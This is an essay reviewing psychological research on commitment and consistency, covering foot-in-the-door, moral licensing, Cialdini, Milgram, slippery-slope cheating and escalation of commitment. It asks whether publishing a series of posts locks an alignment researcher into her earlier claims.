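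In *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, Gorassini and Olson (1995) measured self-perception and compliance in the same people. They asked participants for 5 to 10 minutes' help in preparing an experiment, had them rate their own helpfulness, and then asked them to take part in a much longer experiment. Participants' ratings rose when agreeing to the small favour brought social approval, and fell when they learned that everyone else was doing it too. The small favour also made people more likely to accept the large request. But those who had come to see themselves as more helpful were no more likely to accept it than the controls, while others accepted more often without any change in how they saw themselves.

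This is the most damaging result for the self-perception account. Yet before the experiment, women saw themselves as more helpful than men saw themselves, and this difference in self-image predicted who would accept the large request. A self-image built up over years may guide behaviour in ways a ten-minute favour can't easily change. Gorassini and Olson suggested that the first favour reminds people of an attitude they already hold, so that refusing the next request would feel inconsistent with it. That explanation seems to fit a researcher better, since she normally believes her thesis before she publishes anything.

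Burger and Caldwell reached the opposite conclusion in 2003. Their statistical analysis suggested that changes in self-concept did account for the changes in compliance. Dolinski (2009), in *People in a freezer*, knew of no other study that had shown this, and suspected that the questionnaire might have created the change it was meant to detect. People asked to rate their own altruism have to think about it, which they might not have done otherwise.

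He also raised the more basic objection that self-perception works as an explanation only if nothing relevant happens between the two requests. To find out how many requests people normally get, he had 12 students keep a diary for four days and another 12 spend three days sending a text message after every request. The diary group received an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76% of them. The text-message group received 11.8 and granted 62%.

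At the first group's rate, someone would receive about 28 requests during the three-day gap in the soap experiment and grant about 21. Agreeing to the experimenter's small request would raise the share of requests granted from 75% to 76%. If people judged their own helpfulness by a simple tally, one extra favour would barely change their judgment.

People probably don't just count the requests they grant. Some of the students' requests were for the time or for directions, and granting those is almost no evidence of what someone is like. A stranger's appeal for a good cause is more memorable. Dolinski replies that the effect appears even when the two requests have little in common, and that nine of the first 12 students were asked to fill in a questionnaire during those four days, a typical request in these experiments. It's therefore hard to see why the experimenter's request should stand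 out. A research post is much more likely to stand out, because someone who publishes eight in a year does few other things that resemble them.

Ferguson and colleagues also tested self-perception theory in their review. If the theory is right, real acts should produce more consistency than imagined ones, because they take more effort. Consistency should also be greater when both acts are of the same kind, such as two environmental ones. Each factor seemed to matter alone, but neither did once they controlled for other differences between the studies, including whether a study belonged to the foot-in-the-door tradition.

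This is weaker evidence against self-perception than it appears. As they acknowledge, whether an act is real is only a rough guide to how much effort it takes, since signing a petition is real but easy. Foot-in-the-door experiments also always use a real first act, so the comparison with imagined acts has to come from other kinds of study and can't show whether effort matters within foot-in-the-door experiments.

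A new self-image therefore probably helps cause the effect in some procedures but is unnecessary in others. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk (2017) argues that changes in self-image play a role, but also presents data suggesting that there are two foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms. If so, some results may conflict because the experiments tested different strategies.

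### Who responds

The effect also depends on the person. Cialdini, Trost and Newsom (1995) measured people's "preference for consistency", or how much they want to be consistent and appear so. In their experiment, only people with a strong preference for consistency showed the foot-in-the-door effect. Guadagno and colleagues later studied how this preference relates to a reverse effect, in which agreeing to the small request makes people less likely to agree to the large one.

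*Self concept clarity and the foot in the door procedure* reports a similar split. People with a clear sense of what they are like were more willing to help with a food drive for the homeless if they had first agreed to a small request, while people without that clear sense were less willing if they had. The pattern held with different requests and a different charity, and in a third study people's ratings of themselves changed to match. This gives self-perception some further support, since a person with no settled self-image has little to be consistent with.

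Because of differences like these, a modest average effect could include a large effect on a minority of people. Suppose a small request raises agreement by 16 percentage points overall, but half the population doesn't respond to it. The average gain in the other half must then be 32 points. If the request makes some people in that half less likely to agree, the gain among the rest of them must be larger still.

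No known study has measured preference for consistency in alignment researchers. They might score low, since people on LessWrong often praise those who change their minds in public, or high, since many researchers care about having beliefs that fit together. The questionnaire would be easy to run and would give better evidence than guessing.

Psychologists also disagree about whether inconsistency bothers people because it causes inner discomfort, even when nobody is watching, or mainly because they worry about how it looks. The 1966 sign experiment suggests that appearances aren't the whole explanation, because the people who made the second request seemed to know nothing about the first. Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies with one apparent audience and studies with two unrelated ones, though only 28 of their effects came from studies with two audiences.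 A researcher's readers can look up everything she has posted, so both motives would probably encourage her to stay consistent.

### When a good deed excuses the next act

A first step can also have the opposite effect, called moral licensing, in which doing a good deed makes people more likely to behave worse later. Psychologists have two main explanations for it. In the "moral credits" account, the good deed earns credit that offsets later bad behaviour. In the "moral credentials" account, the deed is evidence of good character, which makes a doubtful act seem innocent. This second account starts from almost the same inference as self-perception ("I'm a good person") but predicts the opposite behaviour.

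The idea became prominent after Monin and Miller (2001) found that people given a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision. The original effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but a joint replication by many laboratories found an effect of 0.15.

Other attempts to repeat licensing experiments failed outright. Results are especially inconsistent for a task in which people write about their own good qualities. Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) found that it led people to give less to charity. Aquino and colleagues (2009) found that it led them to behave more generously, and Blanken and colleagues (2014) found no effect when they tried to repeat Sachdeva's result.

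Two meta-analyses, published in 2015 and 2017, estimated the average licensing effect at just over 0.3 standard deviations. But both included only studies whose researchers had predicted licensing, leaving out many studies in which the same kind of first act might have produced consistency. Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed the data with better methods for detecting publication bias, and concluded that the true average was probably much smaller and might be zero.

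Ferguson and colleagues included studies regardless of what the original researchers had predicted. They found reliable licensing only when the second act was bad, such as cheating, with an average effect of 0.25. When they corrected for missing studies in two ways, the estimates fell to −0.04 and 0.004. They don't take these figures literally, because such corrections are unreliable, but they advise researchers to assume that the true effect is smaller than 0.25.

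Publishing another post isn't a misdeed, so a series mostly falls outside the conditions in which moral licensing has appeared. The nearest equivalent would be a researcher who publicly concedes a small mistake in post 4 and then feels entitled to dismiss a serious objection to post 2. That could happen, but the evidence for licensing is too weak to predict it confidently.

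## Cialdini's account: active, effortful, public and freely chosen commitments

The averages for the foot-in-the-door effect combine many kinds of first step, from answering a survey to wearing a charity's button. Robert Cialdini argues that a commitment most affects what people do later when it is active, public and effortful and they feel they chose it freely, because it then changes how they see themselves. He considers free choice more important than the other three features combined. An essay written in the author's own time and posted under her own name has all four. If he is right, the average effect probably understates the effect of publishing on an author.

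Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University, got many of his ideas by watching people who make a living from getting others to say yes. Rhoads and Cialdini explain why in *The Business of Influence*. Salespeople and fundraisers whose methods fail either drop them or go out of business, so the methods that survive should show what persuades people. This is a good way to find ideas to test, but it can't show why a method works. For example, Cialdini reports that door-to-door companies cut cancellations by having customers fill in the sales agreement themselves. His evidence is an encyclopedia company's own sales-training programme. Even if cancellations did fall, the reason may just be that customers who fill in the form understand better what they are buying.

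### The prisoners' essays

Cialdini's main illustration is the Chinese effort to indoctrinate American prisoners in camps during the Korean War. In his telling, an interrogator began with a statement that hardly anyone would dispute, such as "The United States is not perfect." A prisoner who agreed might then have to list some examples and sign the list. Later he might read it to a discussion group and expand it into an essay. The Chinese could then broadcast the essay with his name on it, and he would find that he had become a collaborator. Because nobody had used strong threats to make him write it, he often changed his view of himself to fit what he had done.

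The camp staff wanted statements in writing. If a prisoner refused to write the answer they wanted, they asked him to copy it from a notebook. They also ran essay contests with prizes of a few cigarettes or some fruit, and occasionally gave the prize to a pro-American essay that conceded a point or two to the Chinese view. Cialdini thinks they kept the prizes small on purpose, since a man who wrote an essay to win warm clothing could tell himself that was his only reason.

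A series of posts that opens with a claim everyone accepts looks uncomfortably similar. But the research on the returned prisoners supports only part of this story. Much of that research comes from the psychologist Edgar Schein, who supervised the Army's major research programme on the prisoners' behaviour, according to the Bureau of Social Science Research (1963). Small steps did matter. Cialdini quotes Schein as saying that most prisoners collaborated at some point by doing things that seemed trivial to them, which the Chinese then exploited. But Schein's book *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) explains the men's cooperation differently. He concluded that "brainwashing" was really intensive indoctrination combined with sophisticated ways of undermining the prisoners' social structure, and that most of the collaboration had no ideological basis. Men who have lost their leaders and can't trust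 one another have reasons to cooperate with their captors, whatever they think of themselves.

Cialdini also has some evidence that beliefs changed. Henry Segal, who led the psychiatric team that examined the returning prisoners, reported that most of them believed the Chinese claim that the United States had used germ warfare. Some thought communism was good for Asia, though not for America. But their captors had controlled their news, in some cases for years, so a prisoner could have come to believe the germ warfare story without writing anything.

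Few prisoners fully converted. *Brainwashing* (1957), an article in the *Journal of Social Issues*, describes the fraction who defected as exceedingly small. Only 21 of the more than 3,000 Americans who survived captivity refused to go home. The article also explains that nobody can settle how many prisoners collaborated, because it is hard to decide which acts count as collaboration. Cialdini's statement that nearly all the prisoners collaborated in some form therefore depends on a very broad definition.

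One of Cialdini's examples also fits badly with his theory. Prisoners knew that the Chinese let only some letters out of the camps, so some men added peace appeals or praise for their treatment to get theirs through. He counts these letters as commitments that helped indoctrinate the men who wrote them. Yet wanting your family to know you're alive is a much stronger outside reason than wanting a coat. Either the letters changed the men anyway, and free choice matters less than he claims, or they didn't, and the letters are poor examples of commitment.

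Nobody randomly assigned prisoners to write essays or not, so we need experiments, not just evidence from the camps, to tell what effect the writing itself had.

### Filling in a form or leaving it blank

Cioffi and Garner (1996), in *On Doing the Decision*, compared active and passive ways of making the same decision. They asked undergraduates to volunteer, in one study for a university committee and in another for an education project on sex and AIDS. Some students volunteered actively, by marking two items stating that they would take part. Others volunteered passively, by skipping two items stating that they would not.

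The students who had responded actively were more extreme in their decision, and the difference lasted for six weeks. Cialdini and two co-authors later reported that 49% of the active volunteers also turned up for the AIDS project, compared with 17% of the passive ones. They found that about the same share of students volunteered either way, which makes it less likely that the passive group simply included more half-hearted people who would never have ticked a box.

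Cioffi and Garner found that active volunteers gave more types of reasons for their decision, and that students who actively refused came to see themselves as more resistant to social influence. If acting on a decision strengthens it, this should be true of refusals too, so a critic who writes a long post against an agenda could become as attached to her position as the agenda's author is to his.

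A large field experiment on blood donation also gives the active feature some support. In *Active Decisions and Pro-Social Behavior*, Stutzer, Goette and Zehnder asked people individually to say yes or no to giving blood. This substantially increased donations among people who had not fully made up their minds beforehand. The economists had expected the question both to help people form a preference and to commit them to it, so the result doesn't show how much commitment contributed. A researcher has usually formed a view by the time she publishes post 1 but may be much less sure about post 6, so having to write something definite could change her mind most there.

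Cialdini thinks even a trivial remark can commit people. Daniel Howard (1990) studied telephone appeals for charity in which some callers asked "How are you feeling this evening?" and waited for an answer, while others said they hoped the person was feeling well. The question led to 33% agreement and the statement to 15%. In Cialdini's explanation, people who have just said they feel fine find it awkward to seem stingy. The comparison rules out simple friendliness, since both openings were friendly. But asking a question also starts a conversation, and people may find it harder to refuse someone they are talking with than someone reciting a script.

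### Signing your name

Cialdini relies on a 1955 experiment to support his claim that public commitments bind more than private ones. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard had New York University students say which of three lines matched another in length. The task was easy, but on 12 of the 18 trials three other apparent participants all gave the same, clearly wrong answer. Each student went through the series twice, once with the lines in view and once from memory, and so had 24 chances to go along with a wrong answer.

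Some students wrote down their own judgment before they learned the others' answers. One group signed their sheets and handed them in. Another group used unsigned sheets, which the experimenters said they wouldn't collect, and later threw them away. Deutsch and Gerard ran the experiment both face to face and with partitions between the participants. Each group had 11 to 13 students.

| What the student did first | Wrong answers out of 24, face to face | Wrong answers out of 24, behind partitions |
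|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed a sheet and handed it in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing the answer down cut conformity by roughly two thirds to three quarters. Signing the answer and handing it in did not reduce conformity further, and in the face-to-face sessions, students with unsigned sheets made fewer errors than those who signed.

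Another group sat behind partitions and wrote on a Magic Writing Pad, a toy slate that they wiped clean after each trial. They made fewer errors than students who had written nothing, but significantly more than students who had signed. When Cialdini retells the experiment, he includes the pad, the signed sheets and the students who wrote nothing, but leaves out the unsigned sheets. His version makes publicity look like the reason some students were so stubborn. The full results fit just as well with the idea that a lasting record made them stubborn, whoever could read it.

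Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the students had treated the unsigned sheet as public. That's possible, since an experimenter was in the room. But the sheet also kept a student's earlier answers in front of her, while the pad did not. If the lasting record is what matters, a researcher might be nearly as committed to a claim in her private notebook as to one in a forum post.

A bigger problem with using this experiment to explain lock-in is that writing an answer down mostly helped the students stay correct. Their first judgments were normally right. Cialdini describes them as holding out against new evidence that they were wrong, but that "evidence" was a group of people agreeing on a wrong answer. A unanimous group is often good evidence, so it wasn't foolish to take it seriously. The same stubbornness could protect a sound post 2 from an unfair pile-on.

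Belonging to a group had a strong effect in the other direction. In another version, Deutsch and Gerard told students behind partitions that the five most accurate of 20 groups would win theatre tickets. These students, who had written nothing down, made 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as similar students with no group prize. People will apparently give up a correct answer readily when they feel they owe something to a team. A researcher with collaborators might therefore drop a good argument as easily as hold on to a bad one.

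Juries are a closer comparison, because jurors argue about evidence and can't check the answer by looking at a line. Norbert Kerr and Robert MacCoun (1985) gave mock juries close cases. The juries deadlocked more often when jurors voted by a show of hands than when they voted by secret ballot. That fits Cialdini's claim that people are reluctant to abandon a position they have taken in front of others.

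Rhoads and Cialdini also describe an experiment in which people faced real contrary evidence. Eva Pomerantz, Shelly Chaiken and Rosalind Tordesillas (1995) showed people with committed views on capital punishment a study that opposed their position. They rejected the study and attacked its methods. We would fear much the same reaction from the author of a long series. But these people were committed before the experiment began, and strongly committed people may differ from others in many ways. They may know more about the subject, for example, and so be better at spotting real flaws in a study.

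### When public support leads to less

The best-known evidence against the publicity claim is a 2014 study of charitable support by Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza. They gave people a pin supporting a cause, asking some to wear it publicly and giving it to others in an envelope. People who had shown their support publicly later helped less than those who had shown it privately. The researchers argued that wearing the pin satisfies people's wish to look good, so they have less need to do more. They thought people given a private token are more concerned with acting consistently with their values.

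In research, this would lead many people to write a first post but not a second. Someone who publishes a worried essay about an alignment problem and is praised for it might feel she has done her part.

Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues (2022), in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?*, point out that in two of the 2014 studies, people who had given token support did not differ significantly from people who had given none. Those two studies therefore show that public support helps less than private support, but not that it does harm. They found few experiments in which a token act clearly reduced later help. In one of these, people who posted a comment on a website were less willing to join an offline action than people who had only seen the site. In contrast, another experiment found that people who publicly shared a video for a social cause on Facebook were more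 willing to volunteer than people who shared one anonymously, although the experimenters had predicted the opposite.

The effect of a first step may depend on why people take it. In the first of their three experiments, Moussaoui and colleagues had 184 students at a Swiss university read a story, either about helping an old person or about trying to impress a job interviewer. A research assistant then asked about half of them to wear a badge supporting blood donation, and asked everyone to volunteer for a few hours on a campaign. The badge multiplied the odds of volunteering by about 4 (95% interval 1.35 to 12.27) after the story about helping, but by only 1.2 (0.37 to 3.90) after the story about the interview.

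The difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. When Moussaoui and colleagues pooled their three experiments, a small first act generally increased support among people who had been thinking about helping others, but had no effect or a negative one among people who had been thinking about making a good impression. Accepting the badge was also less public than it sounds. At a follow-up a week later, 68% of those who had accepted it had never worn it, so for most of them the commitment was saying yes to one research assistant.

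The 1955 and 2014 results may be compatible, because they measured different things. The students judging lines could change their answers only by contradicting themselves, whereas someone who wears a pin and later declines to donate hasn't contradicted anything she said. The pin study is therefore better evidence about whether a researcher will bother to write post 3, and the line study about whether she will withdraw post 2. Publicity could make her less likely to do either, leaving the series unfinished and uncorrected.

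### Harsh initiations

Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills (1959) ran the classic experiment on effort. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter. Others had a much milder test, and the rest had none. All of them then listened to a discussion that Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The women who had gone through the embarrassing test rated it about a fifth higher than the others did. The mild test made almost no difference, so loyalty didn't rise steadily with effort.

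Reading explicit passages may simply have made the women more interested in the subject. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson (1966) addressed this objection by using electric shocks instead of embarrassment, and found that women who received stronger shocks liked the group more.

Studies of real groups have given the idea less support. Hein Lodewijkx and Joseph Syroit (1997) did not find that a more severe initiation made a Dutch student sorority more attractive to its new members. Aldo Cimino and Benjamin Thomas (2022) followed six sets of recruits through months of hazing at an American fraternity and found little support for the theory that hazing increases solidarity. Cialdini cites a survey of 54 tribal cultures in which those with the harshest initiations had the most solidarity, but this may be because cohesive groups are better able to impose harsh initiations.

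The evidence from requests for help is also mixed. Kristofferson, in *Once is not enough*, summarises earlier research as showing that people who make a sacrifice for a cause are more likely to help again, while people whose help requires no sacrifice are less likely to. Yet reviews of foot-in-the-door experiments disagree about whether larger first requests work better. Cialdini himself doesn't always include effort. In an interview for Knowledge@W. P. Carey's *The gentle science of persuasion, part four*, he named only the active, public and voluntary features when explaining what makes commitments strong.

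Initiations are also a strange model for writing. Reading obscenities to a stranger teaches you nothing about whether a discussion group is any good, so you have to justify having done it some other way. An author who spends a month on a post will probably spend part of it looking for mistakes. If she finds none, she should be more confident at the end, but other people will find it hard to tell whether her confidence comes from that checking or from a need to justify the month.

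### Feeling free to refuse

Cialdini argues that free choice matters because people take responsibility for an act only if they can't explain it by a large reward or a strong threat. His main evidence is Freedman's experiment, in which two groups of boys heard slightly different warnings not to play with a toy robot, one of which included a severe threat. At first, only one of the 22 boys in each group touched the robot. About six weeks later, 77% of the severely threatened boys who played with a toy chose the robot, compared with 33% in the other group. The evidence for free choice is weaker in adults, and a test in 39 laboratories failed to find the expected effect on people who wrote essays against their own views.

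Cialdini adds that people find new reasons for a commitment they have freely chosen, so it can last even after the original reason has gone. He illustrates this with a project led by Michael Pallak in Iowa. Interviewers asked householders to save natural gas over the winter. All of them agreed to try, but their gas use showed no savings. Interviewers made the same request to a second group, but promised to name those who agreed in newspaper articles about public-spirited citizens. This group used 12.2% less gas in the first month. Each household then got a letter saying the publicity wouldn't be possible after all, and the group's savings rose to 15.5% for the rest of the winter.

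In Cialdini's view, these people had new reasons to save gas by the time the letter came. They had formed new habits, enjoyed the lower bills and begun to see themselves as conservation-minded. Of his examples, this one should most worry anyone writing a series. By the time someone refutes post 2, the writer also has new reasons to continue, such as colleagues who like the work and arguments she has found since.

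The comparison fails because the letter took away only a bonus. The case for saving gas was as good as before, and the lower bills were real. The objection to post 2 is more like telling the householders that turning down the heating doesn't save gas, which nobody did.

The same is true of an experiment with French smokers that Rhoads and Cialdini describe. Robert-Vincent Joule (1987) asked smokers to come in and fill in a short questionnaire. After they had agreed on a date and time, he told them that they would have to stop smoking for 18 hours beforehand, and gave them a chance to back out. 85% agreed to take part, compared with 12% of smokers who knew about the condition from the start. They accepted a much greater burden than they had expected, but they had learned nothing to suggest that the questionnaire was worthless, and people may be much less willing to accept a bad argument than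 an added burden.

### One petition and four features

Cialdini often illustrates commitment with a study by Joseph Schwarzwald and colleagues (1983) in Israel. The experimenters visited half the homes in an apartment district and asked residents to sign a petition for a recreation centre for people with mental disabilities. Nearly everyone signed. Two weeks later, on a national collection day for the same cause, collectors asked all the residents for money. Of the people who had signed, 92% gave, compared with 53% of those who had not been visited.

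The petition multiplied the odds of giving by about 10. The average effect that Ferguson and colleagues found for such requests corresponds to about 2.2, which would have raised donations from 53% to only 71%. The 92% covers only people who signed, but so few refused that this hardly matters. If one resident in 20 had refused to sign and then given nothing, about 87% of everyone visited would still have given. The petition is a good example of how strong the effect can be when almost everyone already approves of the cause.

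In the interview, Cialdini attributed the result to the petition being active, public and voluntary. The petition may have been all three, but the experiment compared people who had signed it with people who had never been visited. The experiment therefore can't show whether a private signature would have worked as well, or whether the visit alone would have had some effect.

The wider research has the same gap. In *Commitment and Consistency*, Isenberg and Brauer review the conditions that strengthen commitments and treat publicity, activity and freedom from coercion as separate factors, each with its own evidence. They also add irrevocability, meaning that an act creates a stronger commitment when it is harder to undo. No known experiment has varied all four of Cialdini's features together. Testing every combination would take 16 groups, or 800 participants with 50 in each, which is feasible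 for a modern online study. Cialdini's ranking of free choice above the other three features combined is therefore a judgment that has not been directly tested.

We also can't assume that the effects of these features add together. Publishing under your own name brings recognition, which is an outside reason for having written. By the reasoning that kept the prizes in the camps small, an author who can tell herself she posted for the attention should feel less bound by what she said than one who expected no readers.

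## What happens over more than two steps

Almost all the experiments stop after two steps. Only a few researchers have tested whether the effect grows over a longer series, as it must for an eighth post to commit its author more strongly than a second.

### Two feet in the door

Goldman and colleagues (1981) put a medium-sized request between the small one and the target, a procedure they called "two-feet-in-the-door". People agreed to the target more often than they did after a small request alone. The two earlier steps may have added together, or the medium request might have worked as well on its own because it is closer to the target. To find out whether steps accumulate, an experimenter needs a group that receives only the medium request.

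French psychologists have since tried the double procedure on environmental habits. Souchet and Girandola (2013) applied it to saving energy, and Dupré, Meineri and Guéguen (2014), in *Communication engageante appliquée au tri sélectif*, applied it to sorting household waste. Dupré and colleagues combined a persuasive message with one small act, two weakly committing acts or two strongly committing ones. Six weeks later, all three groups reported changing how they sorted their waste, and the change was greater when the acts were more numerous and more important.

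This is fairly direct evidence that a second step can add to the effect of the first, but people reported their own recycling. Those who had taken two steps in favour of recycling may have been more embarrassed to admit throwing bottles in the wrong bin, so the second step may have changed their answers more than their habits. Even if the second step did increase recycling, we still wouldn't know what effect a fifth would have.

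Researchers have given longer chains little attention. Some salespeople use a "four walls" technique, asking several easy questions that invite a yes before they make the real request. *Repeating “Yes” in a first request and compliance with a later request* was the first experimental test of this technique. The technique is a poor model of a research series because it repeats easy questions without much escalation.

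### Milgram's thirty switches

Psychology's most famous example of a long series of steps is the set of obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but most participants didn't know that. The generator's 30 switches rose from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

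Gilbert (1981) suggested that Milgram's graded series of shocks was the foot-in-the-door technique used many times over. Grzyb and Doliński (2017) explain the reasoning in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*. Someone who has agreed to give 15 volts finds the second switch barely different from the first, and each later switch barely different from the one before, so there is never an obvious place to refuse. A series of posts has the same structure if each claims only slightly more than the last.

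Milgram never compared a gradual rise in shocks with an immediate demand for a severe one, so he didn't test whether the gradual rise mattered. Milgram (1963) described a procedure in which an experimenter could vary the source and form of the command, the victim and the setting, and he went on to vary all of them. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants, and coded 14 features that might explain who went to 450 volts, but they did not include the size of the steps.

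Their figures still pose a problem for Gilbert's argument. Every version used the same range of shocks, but the share of participants who went on to give the highest shock varied greatly.

| Version of the experiment | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagreed | 4 of 20 (20%) |
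| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chose the shock level | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The bottom row matters most for a researcher who decides for herself what to publish next. Those participants could increase the shocks in the same small steps, but only one of them went to the maximum. Haslam and colleagues counted three versions in which nobody directed the participant to increase the shocks. In these, 12% went to 450 volts, compared with 49% in the others. Small steps don't seem to lead people to escalate unless somebody is telling them to.

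That comparison has limits. Most participants presumably had no wish to hurt anyone, while a researcher usually wants to write her next post. Repeatedly choosing a mild shock is also consistent behaviour, so consistency pressure may have helped keep participants at the mild levels.

The top row is a problem for Gilbert too. Participants in that version read out the questions while someone else gave the shocks. They had done less to commit themselves than the baseline participants, yet more of them stayed to the end.

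Packer (2008) found that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. The increase from 135 to 150 volts was no bigger than any other, but the demand gave participants a new reason to stop, and some did so after nine earlier steps. Relatively few of those who continued stopped later. In one version of the experiment, 33 of 40 participants went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 went on to 450. This pattern could mean that commitment grew with each step, or only that the less obedient participants had already left. Researchers who reach the eighth post in a series are likewise the ones who didn't stop earlier.

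The obvious way to test Gilbert's explanation is to ask some people for a severe shock straight away. Grzyb and Doliński compared one severe shock with a graded series in 2016, and in 2017 they wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated the explanation empirically. They tested it in two more studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience* (2020), apparently without finding support for it.

Such experiments can easily miss a moderate effect. Researchers now usually stop at the tenth switch, or 150 volts, for ethical reasons, and their groups are often small. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, compared two groups of 40 on a different question. Four people in one group and nine in the other stopped before pressing all ten switches. The difference was not statistically significant, even though its odds ratio of 2.6 is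 larger than the average foot-in-the-door effect.

Another explanation of Milgram's results, unrelated to the steps, is that participants dreaded defying the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis in which, on average, about 55% of participants completed the shocks in versions where stopping required a direct clash with him, and about 11% in versions where it didn't. A researcher can stop a series without confronting anyone by not writing the next post, though publicly withdrawing post 2 would be harder.

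### From small cheating to large

The best evidence on gradual change comes from experiments on dishonesty. *The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people who start with small infractions move on to larger ones. Participants worked through several rounds of problems and could cheat for money. For some, the reward for cheating rose gradually from 25 cents a problem to $2.50. For others, the large reward came suddenly. In the last round, when the reward was the same for both groups, about twice as many people cheated in the gradual group.

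Milgram's studies lack this comparison. Because the final temptation was the same, something about the earlier rounds must have caused the difference. Welsh and colleagues attribute it to moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why a wrong act isn't really wrong. Michael Christian, one of the four researchers, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *the slippery slope is all downhill* that people can easily rationalise small unethical actions. Someone who has excused a 25-cent lie can then use the same excuse for a bigger one.

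But people in the gradual group had also cheated for small sums without getting caught, so they had better grounds for thinking they could get away with it again. This could raise cheating without any change in how they justified it. A researcher whose first post survives criticism also learns from the outcome, and some of what they learn is real evidence about the argument.

The analogy also fails at the first step, because a person who cheats usually knows that it's wrong and needs an excuse, while a researcher who publishes a claim she believes has nothing to excuse. It might fit better if she overstated a result in post 2 and then had to overstate more in post 4 to stay consistent.

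People also seem able to stop without much difficulty. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, the team could prevent cheating in one experiment by having participants think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had the chance to cheat. If a moment's thought is enough to stop people, the earlier rounds can't have committed them very strongly.

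### When the price rises after the yes

In the low-ball procedure, a person agrees to do something and then learns that it will be more burdensome than expected. Dolinski classes it with foot-in-the-door as a "sequential" technique, because in both something comes before the main request. But a foot-in-the-door experiment involves two separate favours, while the low-ball procedure involves a single favour that becomes more burdensome before the person has done it.

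In the classic low-ball experiment, Cialdini, Cacioppo and colleagues (1978) telephoned students and asked them to take part in a study. When the caller said at once that it started at 7 a.m., 31% agreed and 24% turned up. When the caller got a yes first and then mentioned the time, 56% agreed and 53% turned up. Joule's experiment with French smokers used the same procedure and had a much larger effect (85% against 12%), with an odds ratio of about 42, far above anything in the foot-in-the-door reviews. Burger and Caputo's (2015) meta-analysis of low-ball experiments found that the procedure reliably increases compliance.

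The commitment may not be to the task. Burger and Petty (1981) found that the procedure stopped working if a different person announced the higher price, but worked if the same person dropped the original favour and asked for another. People seem to feel they owe something to the person they said yes to. A researcher who sets her own topics has nobody in that position, although she might feel something similar towards a funder or readers to whom she has promised a sequel.

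Most large projects sooner or later involve a low-ball, in which the work grows after the author has committed to it. Our researcher might announce eight posts, expecting each to take a weekend, and discover at post 3 that the rest will need a year of experiments. She might have declined a year-long project at the start, but she goes ahead because she has already announced the series. This could be a poor use of a year, but learning that the work will take longer gives her no reason to doubt what she argued in post 2.

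### When the first decision turns out badly

In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action that they chose themselves. This is closer to her situation after the objection arrives, because the bad news is about whether the original decision was right and not just how much it will require of her.

Barry Staw (1976) had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. Others read that an earlier executive had made the choice. All of them then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly in the following years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made a choice that went badly gave the same division an average of about $13 million. The other three groups averaged between $8 million and $10 million for the chosen division.

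Putting more money into a struggling division can be sensible, since it may need the money most. But students who had inherited the failing division saw the same results and gave it less. These students resemble the imaginary twin who has the researcher's evidence but never published any of it.

The two groups weren't perfectly matched, because the students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better bet, while those who inherited one might have preferred the other. Some of the extra $3 million or more could therefore reflect a sincere belief in the chosen division that one set of bad results didn't change. Staw's experiment can't separate that belief from a need to justify the first choice. The evidence for escalation doesn't come only from his study, though. A meta-analysis covering decades of research (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) found more escalation among people who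 were personally responsible for the first decision and among those who had already invested more.

Staw's students made only two decisions, so his result doesn't show that escalation grows with each further decision. McCain (1986) let people keep investing through repeated failures and found that they escalated mostly at first, then pulled back. In that experiment, the losses eventually had more effect than any commitment created by earlier investments. But investors in such a game get a clear loss in every round, while an alignment researcher may wait years for a result that plainly counts against her, and she can argue about what it means.

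### Three ways that steps could add up

Suppose again that 20% of people would accept a large final request without preparation, and that one earlier step has roughly the average foot-in-the-door effect. That step raises the log-odds of acceptance (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.8, from −1.39 to −0.59, so about 36% of people would accept.

The effect of a second step depends on how the pushes combine. If they add in full, five steps give a total push of 5 × 0.8 = 4.0. If each adds half as much as the one before, five steps give 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.55. If only the latest step counts, five steps give 0.8, the same as one.

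| Earlier steps | Each adds in full | Each adds half the previous one | Only the latest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 73% | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 93% | 54% | 36% |

The first column is the only one in which a long series gets nearly everyone to accept. In the second, most of the effect comes early, and acceptance would never rise above about 55%, even in an endless series.

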